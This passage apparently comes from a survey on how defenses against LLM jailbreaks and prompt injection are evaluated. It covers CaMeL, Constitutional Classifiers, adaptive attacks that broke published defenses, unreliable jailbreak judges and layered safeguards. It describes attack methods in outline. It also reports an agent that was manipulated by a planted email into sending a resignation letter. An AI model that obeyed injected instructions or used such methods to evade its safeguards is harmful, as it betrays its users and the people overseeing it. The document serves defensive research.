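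Anthropic has since added a check for misuse in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it replies, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the most serious ones, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, which may miss some attacks itself. But since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

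### A plan that outside text can't change

Constitutional Classifiers have to recognize an attack to stop it, whereas CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in March 2025, tries to stop prompt injections without having to recognize them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's three parts. A "privileged" language model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A "quarantined" language model reads outside text but can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

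Suppose a user asks an assistant to read Priya's latest email, send the draft budget to the accountant she names, and add the meeting she proposes to the calendar. The privileged model turns this request into a short program:

1. Fetch Priya's latest email.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the accountant's address and the meeting time.
3. Send the draft budget to that address.
4. Add a meeting at that time to the calendar.

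If an attacker edits the email to include an order to forward the whole inbox, nothing happens, because the program contains no such step and the quarantined model can't send anything.

If the attacker replaces the accountant's address, the program stays the same but would send the budget to the wrong person. The policy has to prevent this. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from an email, and the policy might require the user's approval before a confidential file goes to an address from such a source.

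If the attacker changes the meeting time, neither protection helps. The user asked for a calendar entry based on the email, and the assistant creates one with the wrong time.

The difference from an ordinary agent is easy to write down. Let *u* be the user's request and *d*₁, *d*₂, … the outside texts that the agent reads along the way. An ordinary agent and CaMeL then choose their actions by

$$a_t=M(u,d_1,\dots,d_{t-1})\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi=P(u)$$

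where *M* is the ordinary agent's model, *a*_t is its next action, *P* is the privileged model, and *π* is the whole program. An attacker who controls *d*₁ can search for a text that changes *a*_t, as in all the attacks on injection defenses so far. No text can change *π*, because the outside texts aren't among its inputs, and a larger query budget or a cleverer attacking model makes no difference. The guarantee does require that the interpreter has no bugs and that the user's request is trustworthy. If users paste a stranger's text into the request, they give the attacker access to the planning step.

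### Why the large retest left CaMeL out

Nasr and colleagues skipped CaMeL and two similar defenses, Tool Filter and IPIGuard, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the AgentDojo scenarios. A low ASR would have reflected the choice of scenarios as much as the quality of the defense. They recommend testing such defenses on scenarios where an attack is at least possible.

Five of the people who retested the twelve defenses had also helped develop CaMeL. The reason for leaving CaMeL out is sound, but its omission means that the best-known adaptive study contains no independent attempt to break this design.

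Other researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that it stops nearly all the benchmark's injections and completes about as many tasks as an undefended agent. *AutoDojo*, which includes adaptive attacks, tested CaMeL and a related rule-based defense called DRIFT. Across nine pairings of one of these defenses with a model, attacks succeeded 0 to 6.4 percent of the time. Two attacks on an undefended agent using Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded 34.7 and 50.4 percent of the time.

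Without an attack, the agents in those nine combinations completed between 26.3 and 66.7 percent of users' tasks, while the undefended Gemini agent completed 63.2 percent. The range reflects differences between models as well as defenses, so it doesn't show how much CaMeL alone reduces task completion. But Nasr and colleagues expect plan-first defenses to reduce utility noticeably, and several results in *AutoDojo* are low enough to cast doubt on "about as many tasks" as a general description.

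### Tasks and attacks outside the guarantee

Some tasks don't allow a complete plan in advance. If a user asks an assistant to do everything on a list that a colleague has emailed, a planner that can't read the email can't plan the steps. Letting the email determine the steps would again expose the agent to prompt injection. *Learning to Inject* (2026) argues that CaMeL and IPIGuard give up the flexibility that makes agents useful.

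Even when the steps are known, the planner has to write code for data it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can see the format of a tool's output, but CaMeL's planner needs to know beforehand whether a calendar search returns, for example, one date or a list of events. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions lacked this information and that agents needed it for reasonable performance. The original tests of CaMeL had also required adding it. Developers have to write these descriptions only once per set of tools, so this is a smaller problem than tasks whose steps depend on the data.

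Attacks like the changed meeting time are more serious. They corrupt the data that the agent uses for the user's task, rather than giving the agent new instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested them on AgentDojo.

| Defense | ASR, injected instructions | ASR, corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 49.1% |
| IsolateGPT | 0.0–0.7% | 40.7% |
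| CaMeL without policies | 0.0–0.7% | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with policies | 0.0–0.7% | 23.1% |

The ranges in the middle column cover all the defenses in the study. Injected instructions almost never worked even without a defense, because the model had been hardened against them, so that column can't show any benefit from CaMeL. Corrupted data worked about half the time without a defense and nearly a quarter of the time with CaMeL. Some of these attacks made the quarantined model misread where one piece of data ended and the next began, so it passed a wrong value to a correct plan.

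The policies made little difference, although the researchers had extended them to cover unsafe data in the agent's final answer. A policy can forbid an address from an untrusted source but can't check whether a meeting is really at three o'clock. Stricter policies would stop more of these attacks, but the user would have to approve more steps.

### A higher price and a limited guarantee

CaMeL does not prevent jailbreaks, because it treats the user's instructions as trusted. An interpreter also could not catch harmful content by checking its source, because the model itself produces it. Developers who want to stop jailbreaks therefore still depend on a trained model or classifier to recognize harmful content, and can only try to make failures rare and difficult for attackers to cause.

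Constitutional Classifiers have made jailbreaks somewhat harder to find. Attackers have broken several versions, so the classifiers fail, like the other defenses, if the standard is that no attack succeeds. But unlike the twelve defenses in the large retest, they faced thousands of hours of paid attacks before release, and skilled people still needed days to find a universal jailbreak. That much work may deter many attackers, especially if the company notices repeated attempts and closes their accounts. The classifiers offer less protection against a well-funded group, or against anyone who gets a working jailbreak from someone else.

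The work needed for a jailbreak also depends on the tools available at the time. A program such as UK AISI's can replace much of the human labor that the bounties measured, so Anthropic has to repeat its tests as attackers improve. CaMeL guarantees that even better attackers can't change the plan, but a developer has to work out for each new task how much harm false data could do within that plan.

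## What the first evaluations missed

The table compares the original results for the main defenses with the results of later attacks. The original figures for Spotlighting and PIGuard come from Nasr and colleagues, who ran AgentDojo's ready-made attack themselves. Both figures for DataSentinel are the share of injections the detector missed.

| Defense | Original test | Original ASR | Later attack | Later ASR | Attacker access |
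|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | GCG | 0–1% | Zhu and colleagues, fluent suffixes | 88% | White-box |
| R2D2 | GCG on HarmBench | 5.9% | Andriushchenko and colleagues, sample replies and random search | 100% | Replies, token probabilities |
| RPO on Llama-2 | Three known attacks | 0% | Nasr and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 98% | Replies, token probabilities |
| Circuit breakers on Llama-3 | Embedding attack | 9.6% | Schwinn and Geisler, better embedding attack | 51.7%, or 100% with 20 replies | White-box |
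| Circuit breakers on Llama-3 | Average of ten tests | 3.8% | Li and colleagues, people over several turns | 51.7% | Replies |
| Circuit breakers | Average of ten tests | 3.8–9.8% | Nasr and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 100% | Replies, token probabilities |
| SecAlign on Llama-3 | GCG, fixed word | 0% | Yang and colleagues, checkpoint attack | 88% | White-box, training checkpoints |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | Ready-made AgentDojo attack | 2% | Nasr and colleagues, search | 96% | Replies |
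| Spotlighting on Gemini-2.5 Pro | Ready-made AgentDojo attack | 28% | Nasr and colleagues, search | 99% | Replies |
| PIGuard on Gemini-2.5 Pro | Ready-made AgentDojo attack | 0% | Nasr and colleagues, search | 71% | Replies, detector's score |
| DataSentinel | Conditional instruction | 0% | Choudhary and colleagues, reworded instruction | 94% | Knowledge of the design |
| MELON on Llama-3.3 70B | Four fixed attacks | 1.3% | Nasr and colleagues, search | 95% | Replies, design and code |

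Attack success rates rose partly because later attackers usually had better methods, but also because they had more attempts per case and some used different cases.

### Faults in the original tests

Known attacks can make a defense look much stronger than it is, as the results for Meta SecAlign show. Meta SecAlign 70B is Llama-3.3 70B trained to resist injections. AgentDojo's ready-made attack succeeded in 35 percent of cases on the original model and 5 percent on the trained one. The search attack succeeded in 100 and 96 percent of cases, respectively, so the training did very little against it.

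A fixed attack can also make a defense look effective when the underlying model already resists that attack. Nasr and colleagues mention attack success rates as low as 1 percent against prompting defenses. In their detailed results, that figure comes from Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, where the rate was already only 5 percent without Spotlighting. On Gemini-2.5 Pro and ordinary Llama-3.3, the same attack succeeded against Spotlighting in 28 percent of cases.

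Optimizers also give misleading results unless they are adapted to the defense. On one of Zhan and colleagues' agents, ordinary GCG succeeded against paraphrasing only 8 percent of the time, but strings adapted to the defense succeeded 54 percent of the time.

A tight limit on the attack's length has a similar effect. Ordinary GCG did more than three times as well against SecAlign on Llama-3 when Pandya and colleagues raised the limit from the original 20 tokens to 35.

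StruQ and SecAlign were also tested mainly against one injected instruction, to print a fixed word. Jia and colleagues used more varied tasks and found both defenses much weaker against GCG, though part of that gap probably comes from the mismatched prompt templates in the original test. Testing a single instruction is a more serious fault when claiming that a defense is safe than when claiming that it fails, because one instruction that always gets through is enough to break it. It was therefore reasonable for Nasr and colleagues to keep the fixed word when they attacked StruQ.

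Another fault of the original embedding attack on circuit breakers was that it checked only one reply per request. The attack's search goes through many candidates, and an earlier one may work even if the last one fails. Schwinn and Geisler therefore checked replies throughout the search, which accounts for the second figure in their row of the table. This took less computation than restarting the attack many times.

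Tests of detectors often leave out false positives. Some developers report only the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless text. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the 2024 version of PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on OpenPromptInjection and missed no attacks, but it flagged 89 percent of harmless texts.

A high AUC can also hide missed attacks. The detector Attention Tracker had an AUC of 1.00 on the exam questions but missed 69 percent of the injections. Some threshold would have separated injected from clean inputs almost perfectly, but a developer must choose the threshold before seeing the attacks. After Jia's team optimized the injected instruction against Attention Tracker, the detector missed 96 percent of injections on OpenPromptInjection and all of them on the exam questions, though these tests had only 50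 and 25 cases.

### Judges that miscount

In AgentDojo, a program can check whether an agent sent the attacker's email. Even this check sometimes failed in the contest Nasr and colleagues organized, and human judges had to settle appeals. Jailbreaks are harder to score because someone has to decide whether a reply is harmful, and most researchers leave that decision to a classifier or a language model.

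An attack that optimizes a score may raise the score without achieving its goal, a problem called reward hacking. In their appendix, Nasr and colleagues describe an attack on StruQ that raised its score by repeating one string. The score measured only how likely the model was to produce the target phrase.

HarmBench's classifier supplied part of the score in the attacks on RPO and circuit breakers, so any reply it wrongly judged harmful also raised the score. The 98 and 100 percent figures in the table therefore depend on the team's manual check of its successes.

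The HarmBench classifier makes errors even when nobody is trying to fool it. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared it with human labels on 596 replies. It caught 97.4 percent of the harmful replies, but 16.5 percent of those it flagged were harmless, so it counted about 17 percent more successful attacks than people did. Three general language models used as judges caught only 6 to 65 percent of the harmful replies, though most of the replies they flagged were harmful. A GCG attack that used the HarmBench classifier's parameters also reversed 21 of its 30 correct verdicts, making harmful replies pass as safe.

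The measured attack success rate can vary widely with the judge. In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on four older models and had five graduate students assess the replies. For the ReNeLLM attack on GPT-4o mini, the students' majority vote gave a success rate of 22.5 percent. OpenAI's moderation service gave 6 percent, HarmBench's classifier 64.5 percent, GPT-4 77 percent, and a search for refusal phrases 88 percent.

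Over all 20 combinations of attack and model, GPT-4's figures averaged 27 percentage points above the students'. The choice of judge also changed how the attacks ranked. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the CodeChameleon attack came last of the five by the students' figures and second by GPT-4's.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. The students counted a reply only if it gave detailed and correct help. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled a reply harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A judge's disagreement with people therefore means little unless we know what those people were asked to decide.

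Even with that looser definition, automated judges did poorly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four of them against 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models. On a balanced subset, their average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

However, the near-chance result comes from a difficult sample. To save labeling effort, the researchers kept only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. People found 5,205 of these replies harmless and 1,437 harmful, though the paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups. The four judges would probably do much better on an ordinary mix of replies, but this sample shows what can happen when an attacker produces thousands of replies and counts as a success any reply that a judge flags.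 One attack in the study, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest attack success rate on one model before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors on single attempts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

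Here *α* is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it flags. In their example, two systems both give harmful replies half the time, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the replies from each. The expected ASR is still 60 percent for the first system and 46 percent for the second, because the judge flags more harmless replies from the first and misses more harmful replies from the second.

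A defense's near-zero ASR may therefore result from the judge missing harmful replies. If a judge catches only 6 percent of harmful replies and raises no false alarms, a model that always gives harmful replies will have an ASR of 6 percent. A defense can also change the judge's error rates by changing how the model writes. For example, circuit breakers often make a model produce gibberish. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests this could make judging even harder, but the study included no defended models.

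Judge errors don't explain most of the large increases in the table. The AgentDojo results depend on the agent's actions, not a judge's verdict, and Li and colleagues had people review every successful jailbreak. In the replies Schwinn and Geisler checked by hand, the judge missed more successful attacks than it wrongly counted as successful.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

In the contest for human attackers, only 0.4 percent of submissions beat MELON on Gemini-2.5 Pro with reasoning. That sounds secure, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

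$$1-(1-p)^K,\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-0.996^{500}\approx 0.87$$

At that rate, an attacker would have a 50 percent chance of success after 173 attempts and a 96 percent chance after 800, the number of queries the search attack could make.

Real attempts are not independent. People read the agent's response and revise their text, so a later attempt may have a much better chance than the first. After a success, contestants submitted shorter versions of the same attack, which were also likely to work. But someone who keeps resubmitting a bad idea may fail 500 times, and an operator may notice the failures and close the account long before then.

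Scenarios differ in difficulty, so an average success rate across them can be misleading. Suppose attempts succeed 4 percent of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average is 0.4 percent, but 500 attempts per scenario will break only about a tenth of the scenarios. If the success rate were 0.4 percent in every scenario, the same number of attempts would break about 87 percent of them.

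Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect on two Llama 2 chat models. They sent each of 100 harmful requests 49 times at each of 49 settings, including different temperatures, which control how random a model's replies are. The average single-attempt success rate stayed at about 20 percent except at the highest temperatures. But the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more of the requests that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally. Two systems with the same single-attempt success rate can therefore differ greatly in how often they fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

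Some published comparisons mix the two kinds of rate. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89 percent for their own attack and 31 percent for GCG on a Llama 2 model. Chouldechova's team points out that the 89 percent came from the best of 392 replies per request and the 31 percent from a single reply. A request that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts.

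Repeating a request can also work nearly as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova's team sent each of 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, and 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison by Chu and colleagues had reached 88 percent on this model, though with a slightly different judge.

The table at the start of this section has the same problem, because many of the original tests allowed one attempt and the later ones allowed many. Only some of the later studies corrected for this by also running their attacks on the undefended model.

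### Where the cases differ

The attacks in the table require very different levels of access to the model. The embedding and checkpoint attacks need its parameters, while the multi-turn conversations that broke circuit breakers need only its replies. The reinforcement learning attacks on RPO and circuit breakers fall in between because their scores used token probabilities.

The models also differ in age and size. The figures for R2D2, circuit breakers and SecAlign come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 or 2024. The figures for Spotlighting, PIGuard and MELON come from larger models, and Nasr and colleagues also tested these defenses on GPT-5 Mini, released in 2025. These agent results are therefore better evidence about products in use at the time.

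A defense that eventually fails may still make an attacker work harder. The next table gives the median number of queries the search attack needed before its first success.

| Defense | Gemini-2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 58 | 37 |
| Spotlighting | 14 | 73.5 | 37 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 14 | 38 | 37 |
| PromptGuard | 21 | 45 | 53.5 |
| Model Armor | 22 | 76 | 70 |
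| MELON | 20 | 110 | 77 |
| PIGuard | 46 | 82 | 93 |

Spotlighting and sandwiching made almost no difference to the attack success rate or the number of queries an attack needed on Gemini-2.5 Pro and Meta SecAlign. PIGuard more than doubled the number of queries on both models, and MELON doubled it on Meta SecAlign, but a program can easily make a hundred queries.

The medians leave out scenarios that the search never broke, which can make a defense look worse than it is. With sandwiching, the median number of queries for a successful attack on GPT-5 Mini fell from 58 to 38, but the attack success rate also fell, from 75 to 69 percent. Some slow successes may have become failures and dropped out of the median, which would lower it even if attacks got no faster. A larger query budget might not have broken the remaining scenarios, since a single search usually stopped improving after 100 to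 200 queries.

### Gaps in the record

Nasr and colleagues chose twelve well-known defenses with different designs, so we can't infer from their results what share of all published defenses would fail. Athalye and colleagues avoided much of this problem in their work on image classifiers by examining every defense of a certain kind from one conference.

Openness probably also affects which defenses get retested. Schwinn and Geisler thanked the circuit breaker team for releasing its code and models, which made retesting much easier. Defenses from less open teams are harder to attack and may have a better record for that reason alone.

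Failed attacks are also harder to publish, because a failure may mean only that the attackers weren't good enough. Nobody knows how many have gone unreported. Some have been published. Athalye found that adversarial training held up, and *AutoDojo* found that some injection defenses still gave protection, but two examples can't establish how common failed attacks are.

Results can differ even when the defense, model and benchmark are nominally the same. MELON's developers reported an average attack success rate of 1.3 percent on AgentDojo with Llama-3.3 70B. When Nasr and colleagues ran the benchmark's ready-made attack against MELON on the same model, without adapting it, it succeeded 23 percent of the time. They used one attack on 80 cases, while MELON's developers averaged the results of four attacks over 629 cases. It is unclear whether this explains such a large gap.

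Some benchmarks also contain requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 160 "harmful" requests used by Chu's team included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two acceptable. A high attack success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

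A successful retest proves that a defense can fail, but its attack success rate doesn't predict how often the defense would fail in use. The real rate depends on who attacks, what they want and how many attempts they get, and benchmark designers don't draw their cases from a record of real attacks. Nasr and colleagues took their 80 AgentDojo cases from its messaging, travel and office tasks and left out its banking tasks as less realistic, so their results don't directly measure how often an injection would get an assistant to move money.

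## Disagreement over how safeguards should be judged

Researchers who accept the same attack results still disagree about how to judge the defenses. A defense that fails against a determined expert may stop most of the people who attack it. Whether that makes it a good defense depends on what it protects and which attackers its developers meant it to stop.

### What a defense has to survive

Nasr and colleagues take the strictest position, arguing that a defense should not be called robust if any adaptive attack beats it. They set no limit on the attacker's computing resources because they want to know whether a defense works, which they treat as a separate question from how hard it is to break. They add that no experiment can prove a defense robust, and that an evaluator can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

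Jain and colleagues had argued almost the opposite in 2023. They called robustness against white-box attackers "only an aspirational goal" and wanted researchers to focus on gray-box attackers. Companies such as OpenAI keep their models' parameters secret, and Jain's team pointed out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID get much of their security from the same kind of secrecy. Attacks on language models also took far more computation than attacks on images, so the team treated computation as the natural limit on an attacker. They considered a defense worthwhile if it greatly increased the computation an attack required, even if someone could eventually break it.

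The two positions partly overlap. Nasr's team accepts defenses that, like encryption, would take more computation to break than current technology can deliver. Jain's team listed as an open problem whether anyone could prove that attacking a given defense requires some minimum amount of computation. Such a proof would presumably satisfy both teams. They disagree about a defense that costs, for example, a thousand dollars to break, which Nasr's team would call a failure and Jain's team might call useful.

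Schwinn and Geisler used a strong attack for a different purpose, as a "sanity check" on the original evaluation of circuit breakers. Their embedding attack needs access that a commercial chatbot's customers don't have, and they call it unrealistic for such products. But an attacker who can change the input without limit should succeed every time, so the low success rate in the original evaluation suggested that its attack was weak. Their result refutes a claim about the defense but doesn't settle whether the defense is useful. The attack also succeeded every time on models without circuit breakers, so it couldn't have measured how much protection the circuit breakers added.

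Yang and colleagues want developers to run this kind of check before release, using an attacker stronger than any realistic one. They argue that waiting for a realistic attack is risky because repairs take time, some attackers never disclose what they find, and developers can't update copies of an open model that other people have modified. One objection is that a defense might fail such a test and still hold against real attackers. In two cases, later attacks confirmed the weakness that the test had indicated. Yang's suffixes worked on a Meta model whose checkpoints the team had never seen, and Nasr's team broke circuit breakers with ordinary text. Two cases can't show how often a defense that fails the test would still hold in practice.

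### A chatbot, a downloaded model and an email agent

Jain's assumptions best fit a commercial chatbot, where the parameters are secret and the company can limit queries and close accounts. But secrecy stops only attacks that need the parameters, and many of the attacks that broke defenses in 2024 and 2025 needed only the model's replies and sometimes its token probabilities.

The cost of jailbreaking a chatbot remains a useful measure of its safeguards. The British government's AI testing institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so a standard that fails a system if any attack succeeds can't help a customer choose between them. FAR.AI's price estimates for universal jailbreaks are more informative. But these prices fall when attack tools improve, and they measure the cost of finding a jailbreak, while copying a published one costs almost nothing.

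An open-weight model has no secret parameters, and nobody can limit the queries of someone who runs a private copy. Jain's team considered white-box defense of such models uninteresting, because anyone with the parameters can remove the safety training by fine-tuning and doesn't need a jailbreak. This argument is strong for jailbreaks but doesn't apply to prompt injections, where the person who runs the model wants the defense to stay in place. The attacker is a stranger who can download the same model, optimize an injection against it and plant the injection in a web page. White-box tests of an injection defense such as SecAlign are therefore fairly realistic if the defended model is public.

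An attacker who sends an email to an agent usually can't see how the agent responds and doesn't know what the user asked it to do. Yang's team therefore also tested suffixes meant to work on many prompts, such as the one that worked on Meta's model.

Query limits don't help much against this attacker, who can send one message to many people. If an injection works on one agent in a thousand and reaches 100,000 of them, it will succeed against about a hundred. A single success can also do serious harm. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal test in which an attack email was planted in the inbox of a user of OpenAI's Atlas browser. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the browser's agent sent the CEO a resignation letter. A low average success rate doesn't rule out such harm, so the worst-case view of Nasr's team suits email agents better than it suits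 chatbots.

### When imperfect layers add up

Developers often respond to leaky defenses by combining several. If layer *i* misses an attack with probability *m*ᵢ, and the layers make their mistakes independently, the probability that all *n* layers miss it is

$$\Pr(\text{all miss})=\prod_{i=1}^{n} m_i$$

Three layers that each miss a tenth of attacks would then miss only one in a thousand. But layers often make the same mistakes.

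Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, measured how well such combinations work. They tried 19 jailbreak methods on undefended models, chose five to represent the rest, and tested 15 defenses alone and in combination. The table shows three detectors that screen the user's prompt. The second column gives the share of the original attack success rate that remained, averaged over the five attacks. The third column multiplies the single detectors' shares, as if their mistakes were independent.

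| Detectors | Share remaining | Share if independent |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 46.0% | |
| A detector with 20 billion parameters | 29.9% | |
| WildGuard | 20.1% | |
| PromptGuard and WildGuard | 13.3% | 9.2% |
| All three | 5.8% | 2.8% |

Each added detector helped, but the three together let through about twice as many attacks as independent detectors would have. The comparison is rough because the figures are averages over different attacks and come from two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

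The most secure combination that Luo and Han recommend has two input detectors, a step that modifies the prompt, and three output detectors. It reduced the attack success rate by 97.4 percent on the old models, 100 percent on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3 percent on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It added about two seconds to each reply. On the two newer models, it rejected about 8 percent of 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. Without it, the models had refused none of them.

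These results show how well layered defenses work against people who reuse known jailbreaks. Luo and Han acknowledge that they may have missed attacks aimed at particular defenses, because they selected their attacks using models without defenses. An attacker who knows about the layers can search for a single text that gets past all of them. Nasr's team reports that its attacks succeeded even against several guardrails combined.

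More layers of the same kind add little against such an attacker. An injection that reads like a routine office note can pass a detector that looks for suspicious wording, and it will probably pass a second detector of that kind. Layers should do better if they fail for different reasons. If an agent's software blocks it from sending files to unknown addresses, an injection that fools both the detector and the model still can't make the agent send a file to one.

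Defensive layers that don't stop every attack can also help operators detect one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so an operator who logs failed tool calls may notice them early. An attack success rate doesn't measure this benefit.

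Whether it is worth blocking unskilled attackers also depends on how the defense affects ordinary work. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a test in which PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE, a new defense that trains the agent's model. But the agent protected by PromptGuard finished only 16 percent of its users' tasks under that attack, because PromptGuard discarded each flagged document along with the data the agent needed. Mia and colleagues add that a defense may require extra computation at every step of an agent's task.

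### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed. Parameterized queries solved SQL injection by guaranteeing that the database never treats a user's data as a command. A language model has no such boundary between data and commands, and he sees delimiters, detectors and special training as attempts to add one from outside. He therefore compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

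OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion about its own product, writing that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes security guidance for software developers, called it an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

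These are expert judgments, not proofs, and David C's argument concerns current language models. It also doesn't rule out guarantees about the system around the model. He recommends safeguards in ordinary software that limit what the system can do, and cites CaMeL as an early example. He also favors a simple rule that a model reading a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. If an application can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

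Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, give similar advice in guidance described by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). They write that "the model is never the control" and want software outside the model to refuse every tool call that a policy doesn't explicitly allow. They also warn against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An email assistant normally has all three, so following this advice would make it less useful. For example, it might write drafts but leave the user to send them.

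Asking people to approve important actions also has limits. At an October 2026 event covered in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection said a person must always be involved. An Agriculture Department official doubted that agencies had enough staff for this and preferred to restrict agents' privileges and monitor them continuously.

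Some security engineers assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and they judge a safeguard by how much damage is still possible. Researchers who train models to refuse harmful requests or ignore injections usually measure how much less often the model misbehaves. Mia's team, for instance, judges a defense by how much it improves on the model's own refusals.

The disagreement depends more on the problem than on the researcher's profession. Machine-learning researchers built CaMeL, and OpenAI combines training with restrictions on the system. But restrictions on actions don't stop jailbreaks, so a chatbot developer has to rely on a measured reduction in successful attacks.

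### Why weak tests persist

Fixed attack sets, such as the ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, are convenient because a developer can get a result without designing an attack. Nasr's team lists eight works from 2023 to 2025, including some from Meta and xAI, that reused fixed sets of known attacks. The list shows that the practice was common even at large companies, but not why they chose it.

Luo and Han made this choice because they wanted to compare many defenses fairly, and attacks selected against particular defenses could look cherry-picked. They also say that testing every attack against every defense would have been "prohibitively expensive". Their first reason points to a real conflict, because an evaluator should attack every defense in the same way to rank them, but should use the attacks best suited to each one to find out whether it is secure, as Nasr's team did.

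Human testing is also expensive. The contest that Nasr's team organized and Anthropic's first bounty program each paid out tens of thousands of dollars, and few university groups could spend that much on a single paper. Cost is a weaker excuse for leaving out adaptive attacks altogether, because some successful ones, such as Schwinn and Geisler's, needed only small changes to an existing attack.

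Publication incentives probably contribute too, though this is conjecture. A team that breaks its own defense before submitting a paper may have nothing to publish, and the people who designed the defense also decide when they have attacked it hard enough. The weak adaptive tests of image classifiers and of DataSentinel are consistent with this explanation, but also with honest mistakes. Schwinn and Geisler note that much of the harm from a faulty test falls on other people, since researchers spend time correcting it and users may rely on inadequate protection.

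### Proposed remedies and their uptake

Nasr's team asks authors to attack their own defenses by hand, because they are often best placed to find the weaknesses. It also asks them to release their code and give outsiders an easy way to try the defense. It says companies should hire human attackers and tell them how the defense works, though the team didn't tell the attackers this in its own contest.

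Papers from 2025 and 2026 follow the first recommendation to different degrees. Derya and Sunar call adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible claims. They attacked their own replacement for JBShield using full knowledge of how the replacement works, although their printed formula casts doubt on the attack. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026) describes attacks designed around its defense's separate checks of the prompt and the reply. A program rewrote unsafe benchmark prompts to sound educational or defensive. It received only the original prompt and the type of threat, so unlike an attacker, it couldn't learn from failed attempts. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tests attacks on language models used as judges but leaves attackers who know the defense to future work.

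PIPETTE, a defense from researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, had a more demanding test. The researchers trained agents on attacks that used different techniques and taught them to check whether each action served the user's request. According to Help Net Security, known injections succeeded in less than 0.5 percent of attempts on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10 percent of 40 difficult scenarios, which the researchers chose because simple attacks had already worked in them against an unprotected model. The protected version of that model completed 65 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 62 percent for the original. Outsiders may still find stronger attacks, since Nasr's search allowed 800 queries per scenario.

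The same researchers found that the number of attacks used to train or test a defense can be misleading. They retrained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful injections from a tool called PISmith and another on 4,282 from RL-Hammer. Against three new attacks, the copy trained on the larger set failed in up to 19 of the 40 difficult scenarios, and the other failed in up to 11. The larger set produced the weaker defense in two of the three other comparisons as well. The researchers suspect that both tools mostly reworded a few tricks. If so, a company that says its product has withstood thousands of attacks may have tested it against only a few different ideas.

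Researchers also differ in how readily they follow the advice to release code. Luo and Han have published theirs, but Derya and Sunar planned to wait until after peer review.

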